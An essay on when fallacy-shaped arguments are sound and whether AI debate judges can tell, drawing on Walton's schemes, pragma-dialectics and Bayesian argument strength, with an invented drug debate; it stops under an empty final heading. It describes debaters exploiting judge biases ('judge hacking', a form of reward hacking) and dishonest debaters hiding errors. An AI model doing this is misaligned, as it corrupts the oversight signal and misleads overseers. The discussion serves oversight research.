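# When fallacy-shaped arguments are legitimate and whether AI debate judges can tell

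## Fallacies and the judge in an AI debate

A fallacy is an argument that seems better than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from that definition and sets aside the looser everyday sense, in which any popular false belief is a fallacy. Logicians have kept lists of fallacies since Aristotle, and teachers still use them to train students to spot bad reasoning. Fallacies have recently become relevant to AI safety through debate, a proposed method for supervising powerful AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The judge has to decide which arguments deserve weight, and many of those arguments will look like known fallacies.

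Some fallacies are errors of logical form. For example, if rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, it does not follow that it rained, since someone may have hosed the street down. Logicians call other fallacies informal, and only a reader who knows something about the subject can spot them. Irving Copi's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1961) explained eighteen informal fallacies, and his selection became more or less the standard list. Four matter here, the first three from Copi's list and the last from later textbooks. An appeal to authority (*ad verecundiam*) asks the audience to believe a claim because a supposed expert made it. A circumstantial *ad hominem* dismisses a view because the person who holds it has an interest in it. An argument from ignorance (*ad ignorantiam*) treats a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. A faulty analogy relies on a similarity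 too weak to support the conclusion.

### The standard treatment and its critics

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin opened *Fallacies* (1970), the first book-length study of the subject in modern times, by attacking the way textbooks covered it. He called their usual short chapter "the standard treatment" and judged it "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined".

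Part of the trouble was the textbooks' definition of a fallacy. On Hamblin's reading, they took it to be an argument that seems valid but is not, where "valid" means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Johnson (2011), in *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies*, points out that Hamblin reported this definition without endorsing it. The standard is far too strict for ordinary reasoning. Even the best liver specialist is sometimes wrong about livers, so "the specialist says so, therefore it is so" is invalid whether the speaker is that specialist or an actor playing one. The definition also fails to cover begging the question, because an argument that assumes what it sets out to prove is valid, since every claim follows from itself.

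Hamblin thought formal logic was the wrong tool because it leaves out who is speaking, to whom, and what they have already granted. McMaster University course notes on the book describe his alternative, a "formal dialectic" of conversations under rules. The rules fix what a speaker may say at each point, a running record lists each speaker's commitments, and a fallacy is a breach of the rules. An AI debate is roughly this kind of conversation, though machine learning researchers proposed it.

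Textbooks changed less than theory did. About fifty years after Hamblin, Hitchcock's *Textbook treatments of fallacies* examined six introductory textbooks that had each reached ten or more editions. It found little improvement by the standard implicit in Hamblin's critique.

The idea that an argument's form is enough to condemn it lost most of its support among theorists. Doubts about it predate Hamblin. Hansen finds that the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately already held that the "ad" arguments have correct uses as well as fallacious ones. Douglas Walton built this point into his theory of argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning with questions for testing each use. Hinton (2021) goes further and says that medicine, education and the division of labour all rest on appeals to authority. This is hard to dispute, since patients cannot test every treatment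 themselves and have to rely on what doctors tell them.

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) state the view most bluntly in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*. They argue that almost every known fallacy closely resembles sound reasoning, and that this leaves the textbook tradition with a dilemma, which they call the "Fallacy Fork". If a fallacy is a failed proof, it is certainly bad, but hardly anyone commits it, because few people think a scientist's industry money strictly *proves* her study wrong. If it is a looser argument that lends its conclusion some support, real examples are everywhere, but many of them are fine. For example, Boudry argues in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* that readers should treat a study of an antidepressant with considerable caution if the drug's maker funded the researcher.

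Boudry's conclusion that fallacy theory should be abandoned seems too quick. The fork shows only that a label such as "ad hominem" cannot settle whether an argument is bad, and something else might. Boudry himself lists questions to ask about a cited expert, including whether she knows the field, how well her past claims have held up and whether she has a reason to lie. His other point, that arguments range from strong to weak with no sharp break, is harder to answer, and a debate judge still has to name one winner.

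Calling an argument a fallacy does little to establish whether it is bad, so a neutral term is useful. A *fallacy-shaped argument* has the form of a textbook fallacy, whether or not it is a bad argument in its context.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but becomes less reliable once the systems know more than the raters. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches to it.

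*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two AI agents, which may be copies of one system, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries only to raise its own chance of winning. The agents choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In experiments, however, one side is often assigned to lie to see whether honesty wins.

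"AI safety via debate" uses the choice of a holiday as its running example. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations for either place, and doesn't need one if the debaters are strong. If each side makes its best available reply at every turn, the line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

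The debate method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in any given setting.

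The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The human judge is modeled as a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs "true" or "false". On its own, $H$ can answer only the questions it can compute, $H(q)$. If one agent supplies a statement $x$ for $H$ to check, $H$ can answer questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which means that some $x$ exists that $H$ accepts. If an opponent may then reply with any $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means that some $x$ survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer of quantifiers. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

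A debate about how many primes lie below some enormous number shows how a weak judge can settle a question it couldn't answer alone. One agent, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it again. After enough halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction and one primality test to catch a lie about a count that would take far too long to carry out.

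*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any account of oversight has to put learning at its centre, while acknowledging that it is tempting to infer that a person could supervise AI systems that solve problems this hard. A more immediate difficulty for ordinary arguments is that the proof needs the judge to rule without error on the last step. A judge can do that for "this number is prime" but not for "this expert is trustworthy".

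Irving and colleagues anticipated much of this. They worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that people struggle to weigh arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. For the second problem, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated that confidence. Their one reported experiment did not involve these problems. Two programs argued over a handwritten digit before an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel and had no experts to cite. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the method with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that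 nobody, including the honest debater, can locate.

### What the verdict is for

A judge's mistake in debate training can shape how a system argues from then on, because the verdict is the reward. In the 2018 plan, the system debates during training and can afterwards answer without debating. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also proposed training a second model to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. A human judge's weakness for impressive credentials, for example, would pass to the predictor and then to the debaters, and a user who sees only the final answer would have no transcript in which to notice it. Training of this general kind is already under way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward.

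Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the judge their main subject in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They described debate as an amplifier, so a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points the bias out may end up less biased, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They guessed that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, but admitted that this was only intuition and that nobody knew whether people are above the threshold. The first item on their list of open questions includes the risk that a judge picked at random might fall for convincing fallacious reasoning, which AI systems would then learn to use.

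They wanted social scientists to find out, and saw no need to wait for better AI. Two people could debate a question whose answer the experimenters know, with a third person as judge. In one of their own informal trials, the lay judge misunderstood a question from theoretical computer science. The honest debater never realised this, so didn't correct the misunderstanding, and lost to the liar. In the next trial they let a judge ask questions.

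*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for debaters exploiting a judge's biases. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward from the judge's errors instead of from doing the task well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts towards the side using it. The underlying difficulty, they say, is that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

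### An invented debate about a drug

The following debate is made up, including the drug and everyone involved. Halvetine is a new pill for preventing migraine. One AI debater, Pro, argues that adults can safely take it for years, and the other, Con, argues that they can't. The judge is an educated adult with no medical training who sees only the transcript.

Pro begins by citing Dr Lind, a liver specialist who has reviewed halvetine and considers it safe. Con replies that Lind takes consulting fees from the company that makes it, so her opinion should count for little. Con adds that halvetine closely resembles an older migraine drug that damaged patients' livers and was withdrawn. Pro answers that no trial of halvetine has found harm, and the debate ends there.

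A student with a modern textbook's list of fallacies could quickly label the four arguments an appeal to authority, an *ad hominem*, a faulty analogy and an argument from ignorance. Whether any of them is actually fallacious depends on facts that could differ without changing a word of the transcript. Lind may have led the most thorough review of the liver data, or she may have skimmed a summary. Her fees may be half her income or payment for one lecture a decade ago. The two drugs may break down into the same toxic compound, or they may have little in common beyond treating migraine. "No trial has found harm" may refer to ten thousand patients who had regular blood tests for five years, or to sixty patients over six weeks whose livers were never tested.

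So the judge can make two kinds of error. One is to accept a bad use of an argument form, for instance by taking six weeks of not looking as proof of safety. The other is to reject a good use, for instance by dismissing five years of clean blood tests as "an argument from ignorance".

Teaching people to spot fallacies guards against believing bad arguments, but it may also encourage them to reject good ones. Boudry used to have his students look for fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see them everywhere, but most of their examples turned out to be wrong when examined more closely, and after a few years he dropped the exercise. This is one teacher's recollection, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the same complaint from Hitchcock in 1995, along with the reply that perfunctory teaching is to blame. Software built to flag fallacies runs the same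 risk. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) observes that such a system will inevitably encounter correct arguments, and a detector that reacts to form alone will flag those too.

In debate, wrongly rejecting an argument can do more harm than it would in a seminar. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand, because this keeps debates short. Under that rule, a debater who persuades the judge to see a fallacy where there is none may win the debate, and training then rewards this tactic. A judge can't avoid the problem by being strict. A judge who rejected all four moves in the halvetine debate would never believe a bad argument, but would also have no basis for a decision, since those moves are the only evidence in the transcript.

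## Argumentation schemes and critical questions

A judge who can't sort the four halvetine arguments by their form needs another test. One of the most widely used comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on argumentation schemes. He held that many textbook fallacies are misuses of reasonable schemes. Most of the main schemes come with *critical questions* about the usual ways an argument of that pattern goes wrong. Arthur Hastings had already paired schemes with questions in his 1963 doctoral thesis, and Walton, Reed and Macagno's *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) collects schemes from across the literature. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022), Lumer counts 60 main schemes and 44 variants in the collection.

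### How a presumption rises and falls

Walton and colleagues introduce the idea with two hikers in Banff, Helen and Bob. Bob points out what look like bear tracks and says that a bear must have come this way. His premises are that the tracks are there and that tracks of this sort generally mean a bear. They don't prove his conclusion, since pranksters could have planted the tracks. But if Helen accepts both premises and has no evidence of trickery, she should accept the conclusion for now. Bob has given her a *presumptive argument*, one that justifies accepting its conclusion until somebody raises a good objection.

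Helen can reply with a critical question. A standard one for an argument from a sign, such as tracks, is whether something else would explain the sign better. If Bob has no adequate answer, his argument loses its force and Helen no longer has to accept that a bear came past. If he answers well, the argument regains its original weight. Godden and Walton (2007) point out in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that new information can always defeat an argument of this type, so it stays open to question until the conversation ends.

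A conclusion accepted only provisionally can still have strong support. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) criticises Walton for making presumptions sound more tentative than they are. Its example is a doctor who prescribes ibuprofen for an arthritic knee. He has looked inside the joint, he specialises in such knees, his advice matches standard practice, and nothing about the patient rules the drug out. New facts could still overturn his advice, but it would be unreasonable to doubt it without such facts.

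An objection to Bob's argument can challenge either his inference or his conclusion. If Helen finds a pair of carved wooden paws behind a bush, the tracks are no longer good evidence of a bear, but the paws are no evidence that the trail was free of bears. Philosophers call this kind of objection an *undercutter*. If a ranger had watched the trail all night and seen only deer, that would be a *rebuttal*, because it counts against the conclusion itself.

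The difference between undercutters and rebuttals matters to anyone who has to pick a winner, because a successful undercutter removes a reason for believing a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Few critical questions look for rebuttals. Of the 168 questions in the 2008 collection, Lumer puts three in that class and 64 in the class that looks for undercutters. Most of the others check the premises.

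### Argument from expert opinion

Pro's first move in the halvetine debate fits a scheme with two stated premises, that someone is an expert in the subject a claim belongs to and that she says the claim is true. The conclusion is that the claim is true. An unstated premise connects them, that if an expert in the field says something, it is plausible. Six critical questions go with the scheme. In the table, the third column follows Godden and Walton, and the last follows Walton's *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (2010).

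| Question | As put to Pro about Dr Lind | What a bad answer damages | Is asking enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is she as an expert? | The link | Yes |
| Field | Does the claim fall within her field? | The premise that she is an expert on this subject | Yes |
| Opinion | What did she say, and does it imply Pro's claim? | The premise that she said so | Yes |
| Trustworthiness | Is she personally reliable? | The link | No, Con needs evidence |
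| Consistency | Do other experts agree with her? | The link, and perhaps the conclusion | No, Con needs evidence |
| Backup evidence | What evidence does her opinion rest on? | The link | Yes |

The last column reflects what people vouch for when they cite an expert. Pro implies that Lind is credible, works in the right field, said what Pro reports and had evidence for it, so Pro has to support these points if asked. Nobody normally assumes that an expert is dishonest or disagrees with her colleagues, so a critic who claims either has to give grounds. The consistency question can cast doubt on the conclusion as well as the link. If most liver specialists think halvetine is harmful, their opinion makes Lind look less reliable and is also a reason to think the drug is unsafe.

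Con's reply about the consulting fees fits a different scheme, the *ad hominem* that alleges bias. In this scheme, a person has an interest in the answer, and people with an interest are less likely to weigh both sides fairly, so her opinion deserves less credit than it otherwise would. To test the charge, a judge can ask what shows that she has the interest and whether it is strong enough to distort her judgement on this point. The conclusion concerns only how far to trust Lind, not how halvetine affects the liver.

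Walton's writings place bias under different questions among the six. Godden and Walton discussed it under expertise, but Walton later, in 2010, treated it as a matter of trustworthiness. On the 2010 account, a critic needs evidence to challenge an expert's trustworthiness, but merely asking is enough to cast doubt on her expertise. The 2010 placement is the better rule for a judge, because otherwise a debater could weaken any expert's testimony just by asking who pays her.

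### The same words, twice

Suppose Lind led the review of ten thousand patients who had regular blood tests for five years. Other liver specialists agree with her, and her only payment from the company was for one lecture a decade ago. Pro's appeal to her holds up under all six questions, with one restriction. A liver specialist has no special authority on what a drug does to the heart, so her opinion supports the claim that halvetine is safe for the liver but not the broader claim that it is safe. In this version it is Con who commits a fallacy, because one old lecture fee is poor evidence that Lind misread five years of blood tests and falls far short of showing that her opinion "should count for little".

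Now suppose that Lind skimmed a company summary of a six-week trial, and that the company provides half her income. Pro's citation is now a fallacy, and Con can expose it by asking what her opinion is based on. The citation of the careful Lind is its *matched valid argument*, a sound argument that uses the same scheme and passes the critical question that the fallacy fails. Con's charge of bias is now reasonable if Con can document the payments. It would become a fallacy again if Con concluded from it that halvetine damages the liver, since a paid expert may still be right.

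If Lind turned out not to be a doctor, it would be less clear whether the appeal to Lind's opinion was a fallacy. Walton discusses an advertiser who presents a film star as an expert on skin cream, and he hesitates to call the argument a fallacy because it may simply have a false premise. He is surer about another misuse, which he considers more serious. If Con asks what Lind's opinion is based on, Pro might answer that Con is not a doctor. That may well be true, but Pro is treating an expert's word as beyond question and leaving Con no way to test it, which a judge could notice without knowing anything about the liver.

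The schemes help less with mixed cases. If Lind led the careful review but also draws half her income from the company, the backup evidence question has a good answer and the trustworthiness question has a bad one. A judge following Walton would consider both answers but would have to guess how much weight Lind's opinion still deserved.

### Why bad arguments look good

The critical questions show what is wrong with a bad argument, but not why people fall for it. Walton looks for the explanation in heuristics, the quick rules of thumb that people use when they lack time or information. One is to defer to experts. He writes it as a stripped-down scheme, or *parascheme*: an expert says that something is true, therefore it is true. The parascheme leaves out the premise that links expertise to truth, along with everything the critical questions would check.

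Heuristics are often good enough, and sometimes they work better than more complex methods. Walton borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, a rule for sorting heart attack patients that uses at most three facts. Systolic blood pressure below 91 means high risk. Otherwise, an age under 62.5 means low risk. For everyone else, the doctor checks whether the heart is beating more than 100 times a minute. Gigerenzer's group reported that this rule classified patients more accurately than some far more complex statistical methods.

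According to Walton, a fallacy is persuasive because it resembles an inference that has usually worked. The person who falls for it reacts as he often has before, in a case where he should have stopped to think. He doesn't confuse the scheme with the parascheme, and may never have heard of either. Pro's last argument, that no trial of halvetine has found harm, encourages the same quick reaction. It is a reason to believe the drug is safe only if the trials would probably have found any harm there was, and a hurried listener doesn't consider that.

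This seems plausible, but Walton offers it as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. It also applies only to fallacies that are based on a scheme. He lists twelve, including all four from the halvetine debate, and says that others, such as equivocation and begging the question, don't appear to fit a particular scheme. If he is right, people should do better when they have time to ask the critical questions. An AI debate can provide that time and an opponent with good reason to ask them, but it also gives the side with the weak argument a reason to rush the judge.

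### Fallacies as broken rules

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the Amsterdam school of argumentation theory known as pragma-dialectics, began from the conversation instead of the argument. They described an ideal *critical discussion*, in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion by reasoning. A fallacy is a move that breaks one of the rules of such a discussion and so gets in the way of settling it. In *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992) they gave ten rules, which in paraphrase are:

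1. Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a view or doubting one (the freedom rule).
2. Whoever puts forward a view must defend it on request.
3. An attack must address the view that the other party actually put forward.
4. A defence must consist of arguments that bear on the view in question.
5. Neither party may invent unstated premises for the other, or disown their own.
6. Neither party may pass something off as agreed, or deny what both have agreed.
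7. A defence is conclusive only if it uses a suitable argumentation scheme and applies it correctly.
8. The reasoning must be valid, once both parties have filled in the unstated premises.
9. A party whose defence fails must give up the view, and a party who meets a successful defence must give up the doubt.
10. Both parties must speak clearly and interpret each other carefully.

This account also uses schemes, in its seventh rule, although Godden and Walton note that pragma-dialecticians recognise only three broad types, based on signs, comparisons and causes. The two accounts often lead to the same verdict. Citing the careless Lind misapplies a scheme and so breaks the seventh rule, while telling Con that only doctors may question her breaks the first.

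Van Eemeren and Grootendorst disagree with Walton about attacks on the other debater. Suppose Con tells the judge to discount Pro's arguments because the maker of halvetine also trained Pro. In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's original treatment, a personal attack on an opponent breaks the freedom rule even if the accusation is true, because it is an attempt to deny the opponent a say. Walton treats Con's attack as another charge of bias, which may be reasonable if Con can support it. They don't disagree about Lind, because she is a source and not a party to the discussion, so the freedom rule doesn't protect her from questions about her fees.

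The stricter rule seems right for anything the judge can check, since who makes a point doesn't affect whether it is sound. Walton's view fits better when Pro asks the judge to take something on trust. A general accusation that Pro would say anything to win is useless under either view, because Con's training gives it the same incentive.

The ideal of a critical discussion fits AI debate only loosely. The two parties to a critical discussion want to settle their disagreement, and the ninth rule obliges one of them to give way. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to give way, and a third party decides for them. Settling a disagreement also does not guarantee finding the truth, since two people who share a mistaken assumption could follow all ten rules and agree on something false.

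According to Hundleby (2024), in *The Douglas Walton Reader*, Walton objected that pragma-dialecticians define fallacies as rule violations without independently justifying the rules. Pragma-dialecticians reply that each rule removes an obstacle to settling disagreements, and they have run experiments on whether ordinary people accept the rules.

### What justifies the schemes?

Walton's critics have asked him much the same question. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* observed that people's habit of arguing in a certain pattern doesn't show that their premises support their conclusions. This is the main point of Lumer's long critique. Walton collected real arguments, sorted them by type and judged which types were strong, but on Lumer's reading never said what standard he was using.

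Lumer holds that correctly filling in a scheme should guarantee that the conclusion is acceptable, meaning true, probably true or close to the truth. By his count, 79 of the 104 schemes fail this standard. Four of those contain a false premise, and another 18 need only simple additions. The other 57, including nearly all the schemes for analogy, have no easy repair. Argument from expert opinion is among the schemes that are easy to repair. These are one critic's classifications, based partly on criteria from his own theory, and he concedes that the line between easy and hard repairs is vague.

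He illustrates a repair with a closely related scheme, in which the source is in a position to know. He adds three premises: the source is honest, what honest people say within their competence is true about 95% of the time (an illustrative figure), and the listener has no better information. The conclusion is then that the claim has a probability of 0.95.

Walton had rejected this approach because two such sources can contradict each other. A claim and its denial would then each have a probability of 0.95, but their probabilities must add up to 1. Lumer answers that the premise about better information stops being true once the second source speaks. This removes the contradiction, but he admits that the listener may then be unable to draw any useful conclusion.

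Lumer's other main objection concerns the role of dialogue, and it bears directly on AI debate. In the halvetine transcript, Con never asks what Lind's opinion rests on. If an argument stands until someone asks a question that its author can't answer, Pro's argument stands, even in the version where Lind only skimmed a summary. Lumer finds this absurd, since the same argument would then be good or bad depending on how gullible the listener is. He thinks critical questions help people find faults that an argument already has.

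Lumer seems right about this, and Godden and Walton had already conceded part of the point. They wrote that an argument is acceptable only if its author *could* answer its critical questions, whether or not anyone asks them. A debate judge, however, sees only the questions that the other side raises, so an argument may survive a debate because a weak opponent missed the question that mattered.

Walton and his defenders have offered several justifications for the schemes themselves. Godden and Walton adopt one from the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who argues that someone who accepts the premises and can point to no exception, but still rejects the conclusion, is treating the less plausible option as the more plausible one. But this assumes that the premises make the conclusion more plausible, which is what the critics want explained.

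They also answer Robert Pinto, who had argued that schemes can't set a standard because some arguments that fit them are bad. They reply that, by the same reasoning, valid deductive forms would set no standard either, since people can fill them with false premises. This reply is fair, though it defends schemes in general and not any particular one.

Before Lumer's critique, Walton and Giovanni Sartor gave a more promising answer in a 2013 paper, which Lumer quotes and discusses. They treat deferring to experts as a policy. Expertise tends to produce true beliefs, people usually say what they believe, and true beliefs usually lead to better choices. So someone who trusts experts unless there is a reason not to should do better than someone who doesn't. Lumer agrees that this goes in the right direction, but objects that it is only a sketch for a single scheme and that it relies on a faulty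 inference. If most As are B and most Bs are C, it doesn't follow that most As are C, because the As may fall among the few Bs that are not C.

The sketch is probably enough to show that the expert opinion scheme deserves some trust, since people who answered a field's questions no better than laypeople would hardly count as experts. Each of the other schemes needs its own defence.

In *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, Becker defends the schemes as practical tools while conceding most of the theorists' points. He argues that every critical question is either an unstated premise phrased as a question or a general rule of sensible conversation, such as "clarify vague words". Assessing an argument properly means writing out all its premises and checking each one. Nobody can do that in the middle of a dispute, but someone who has memorised a few schemes will know at once where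 to probe. Becker thinks 60 schemes are too many for this and three too few. He adds that a conclusion needs to be only as reliable as the risk of acting on it demands, so evidence good enough for small talk about halvetine would be too weak for a decision to take it for years.

### The Fallacy Fork

Another objection is the Fallacy Fork, the argument by Boudry and colleagues that strictly defined fallacies are rare and more loosely defined ones are often reasonable. Their example of inferring a cause from a sequence of events (*post hoc ergo propter hoc*) shows how much depends on context. Someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better three days later and credits the pill. Someone else eats a wild mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The two inferences have the same form, but the second is sensible because mushrooms can be poisonous, while homeopathic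 pills contain nothing that could work. The mushroom inference becomes weaker if the person is prone to airsickness and is on a plane that has just taken off.

In these cases, it matters whether there is a plausible mechanism, how likely the effect was anyway and how serious a mistake would be. None of this is visible in the argument's form. A theorist can write such conditions into a scheme, but Boudry and colleagues think the word "fallacy" then adds very little. They quote Walton's view that the error in *post hoc* arguments is leaping too quickly to a conclusion without considering other factors, and reply that this "leaves almost all the work to be done". They say pragma-dialectics faces its own version of the fork.

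Others had defended the concept of fallacy before the fork appeared. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* rejects the view that fallacies exist only in textbooks and logicians' minds. It defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs fairly often in real arguments and tends to deceive, whether or not the speaker intends it to. On this definition a fallacy doesn't have to be a failed proof, so the careless version of Pro's appeal to Lind would qualify if people often cite experts who haven't looked at the evidence. Walton (2011), in *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, accepts that many arguments traditionally called fallacies are reasonable in a properly conducted dialogue, and sets out conditions for judging when such an argument has become fallacious.

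According to both replies, form alone can't show that an argument is bad. But Boudry and colleagues go too far when they suggest that little remains once the conditions are in place. "Don't leap too quickly" is poor advice, but "ask what the expert's opinion rests on" is specific enough to separate the good citation from the bad one in the halvetine case.

Even refusing to take questions is a fallacy only in some contexts, so a judge can't always recognise it from the transcript alone. An expert who has answered the same question five times may reasonably decline to answer it again. A judge can still use the form of an argument to decide what to ask.

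## Measuring argument strength with probability

Critical questions help a judge find the weak points of an argument, but they don't measure how strong the argument is when some answers are good and others are bad. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use probability to measure this. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they argue that the same form of argument can be strong or weak depending on its content, and that probability theory can explain the difference. Kevin Korb independently took a similar approach in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* and found more merit in the traditional fallacies than people generally acknowledge.

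### Bayes' rule

On this account belief comes in degrees, from 0 for a claim that is certainly false to 1 for one that is certainly true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the degree of belief a listener should have after hearing an argument:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)+P(e\mid\neg h)\,P(\neg h)}$$

- $h$ is the claim, and $\neg h$ is its denial.
- $e$ is the evidence, meaning whatever reason the speaker gives for the claim.
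- $P(h)$ is the *prior*, the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing the argument. $P(\neg h)$ is 1 minus the prior.
- $P(e\mid h)$ is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true.
- $P(e\mid\neg h)$ is the probability of getting the same evidence if the claim is false.
- $P(h\mid e)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the claim once the listener has the evidence.

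The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\neg h\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid\neg h)}\times\frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and makes no difference if the ratio is exactly 1. In *A normative framework for argument quality*, Hahn and Hornikx (2015) give the example of someone wondering whether London attracts tourists. Crowds carrying cameras support the claim, but cars with four wheels make no difference, because they would be there with or without tourists.

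### Arguing from a lack of evidence

Pro's last argument in the halvetine debate was that no trial had found harm. Let $h$ be "halvetine is safe" and $e$ be "no trial has found harm". Suppose the judge starts undecided, with a prior of 0.5, and that trials of a safe drug come back clean 95% of the time. The judge still needs the probability of a clean result if halvetine is harmful, and that depends on how good the trials are at catching harm. If they catch it 90% of the time, they miss it 10% of the time, and the probability that halvetine is safe becomes

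$$\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.10\times0.5}\approx0.90$$

If the trials detect harm only 20% of the time, the 0.10 becomes 0.80 and the answer drops to about 0.54. The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 1.2. Five years of regular blood tests might be strong evidence like the first case, and six weeks without a liver test weak evidence like the second.

Trials that *do* find harm are usually stronger evidence than trials that don't. With the same assumptions, the figures are:

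| Chance that the trials catch real harm | Probability of safety if they find none | Probability of harm if they find some |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Even the poor trials provide good evidence when their results are positive, because they rarely produce false positives. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, report that positive results make stronger arguments than negative results for a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests. This may be why arguments from ignorance have such a bad reputation, though the table also shows that a good argument from ignorance can be stronger than a poor positive argument.

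The textbook example is "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". We would expect to lack such a proof whether or not ghosts exist, so its absence barely moves the odds, and most people's prior for ghosts is already low. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. At the other extreme, *Rational argument, rational inference* describes someone who infers that a book is in the library because the catalogue doesn't list it as on loan. This is a very good argument if the catalogue records nearly every loan.

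This account also works if, as Boudry points out, arguments range from strong to weak without a sharp break. A judge can keep a running probability for each answer and use a rule to name the winner, such as picking the answer that ends up above 0.5. Six weeks of clean trials are slight evidence for safety, and Pro commits a fallacy only because it presents them as strong evidence.

Ten poor trials, each with a ratio of about 1.2, would together raise the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.85 if their errors were independent. But if all ten missed liver damage because none of them tested livers, the last nine would add almost nothing. Similarly, if Lind formed her opinion by reading the clean trials, a judge who has already counted those trials shouldn't also count her opinion in full.

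Listeners with different priors will reach different conclusions from the same argument. Someone who gave halvetine a 0.1 chance of being safe would raise that to 0.51 after the good trials, while the undecided judge reached 0.90. Both can still agree that the trials multiplied the odds by 9.5. Hahn and Oaksford point out that if two rational people disagree about an argument's strength, and not only its conclusion, they must differ over something besides their priors. A judge can use this to work out what the debaters disagree about.

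### Slippery slopes

Someone making a slippery slope argument opposes a first step on the grounds that it will lead, through other steps, to something bad. Suppose Con says that if regulators approve halvetine for migraine, doctors will prescribe it for ordinary headaches, pharmacies will then sell it without a prescription, people will take it every day, and there will be a wave of liver failure. The probability that all four steps follow approval is the product of their probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened. If each is 0.9, the product is $0.9^4\approx0.66$. If each is 0.5, it is $0.5^4\approx0.06$. A listener who finds each step about as likely as not may overlook how unlikely the whole chain is.

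But the argument can still have force when the probability is small. Slippery slopes are arguments about what to do, so Hahn and Oaksford evaluate them with decision theory, which weighs the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. They compare the claim that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use with the claim that it will make people listen to more reggae. Even if the two effects were equally likely, only the first would be much of a reason against legalisation. And if the harm from a wave of liver failure would be twenty times the benefit of approving halvetine, a 0.06 chance of causing one would outweigh that benefit.

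Some slippery slopes are real. Hahn and Oaksford cite cases from legal history, and salespeople use the same mechanism when they ask for a small favour before a large one. But Hahn and Oaksford find it implausible that banning automatic weapons would be the first step towards a communist state, because that chain of events is so unlikely.

### Charges of bias

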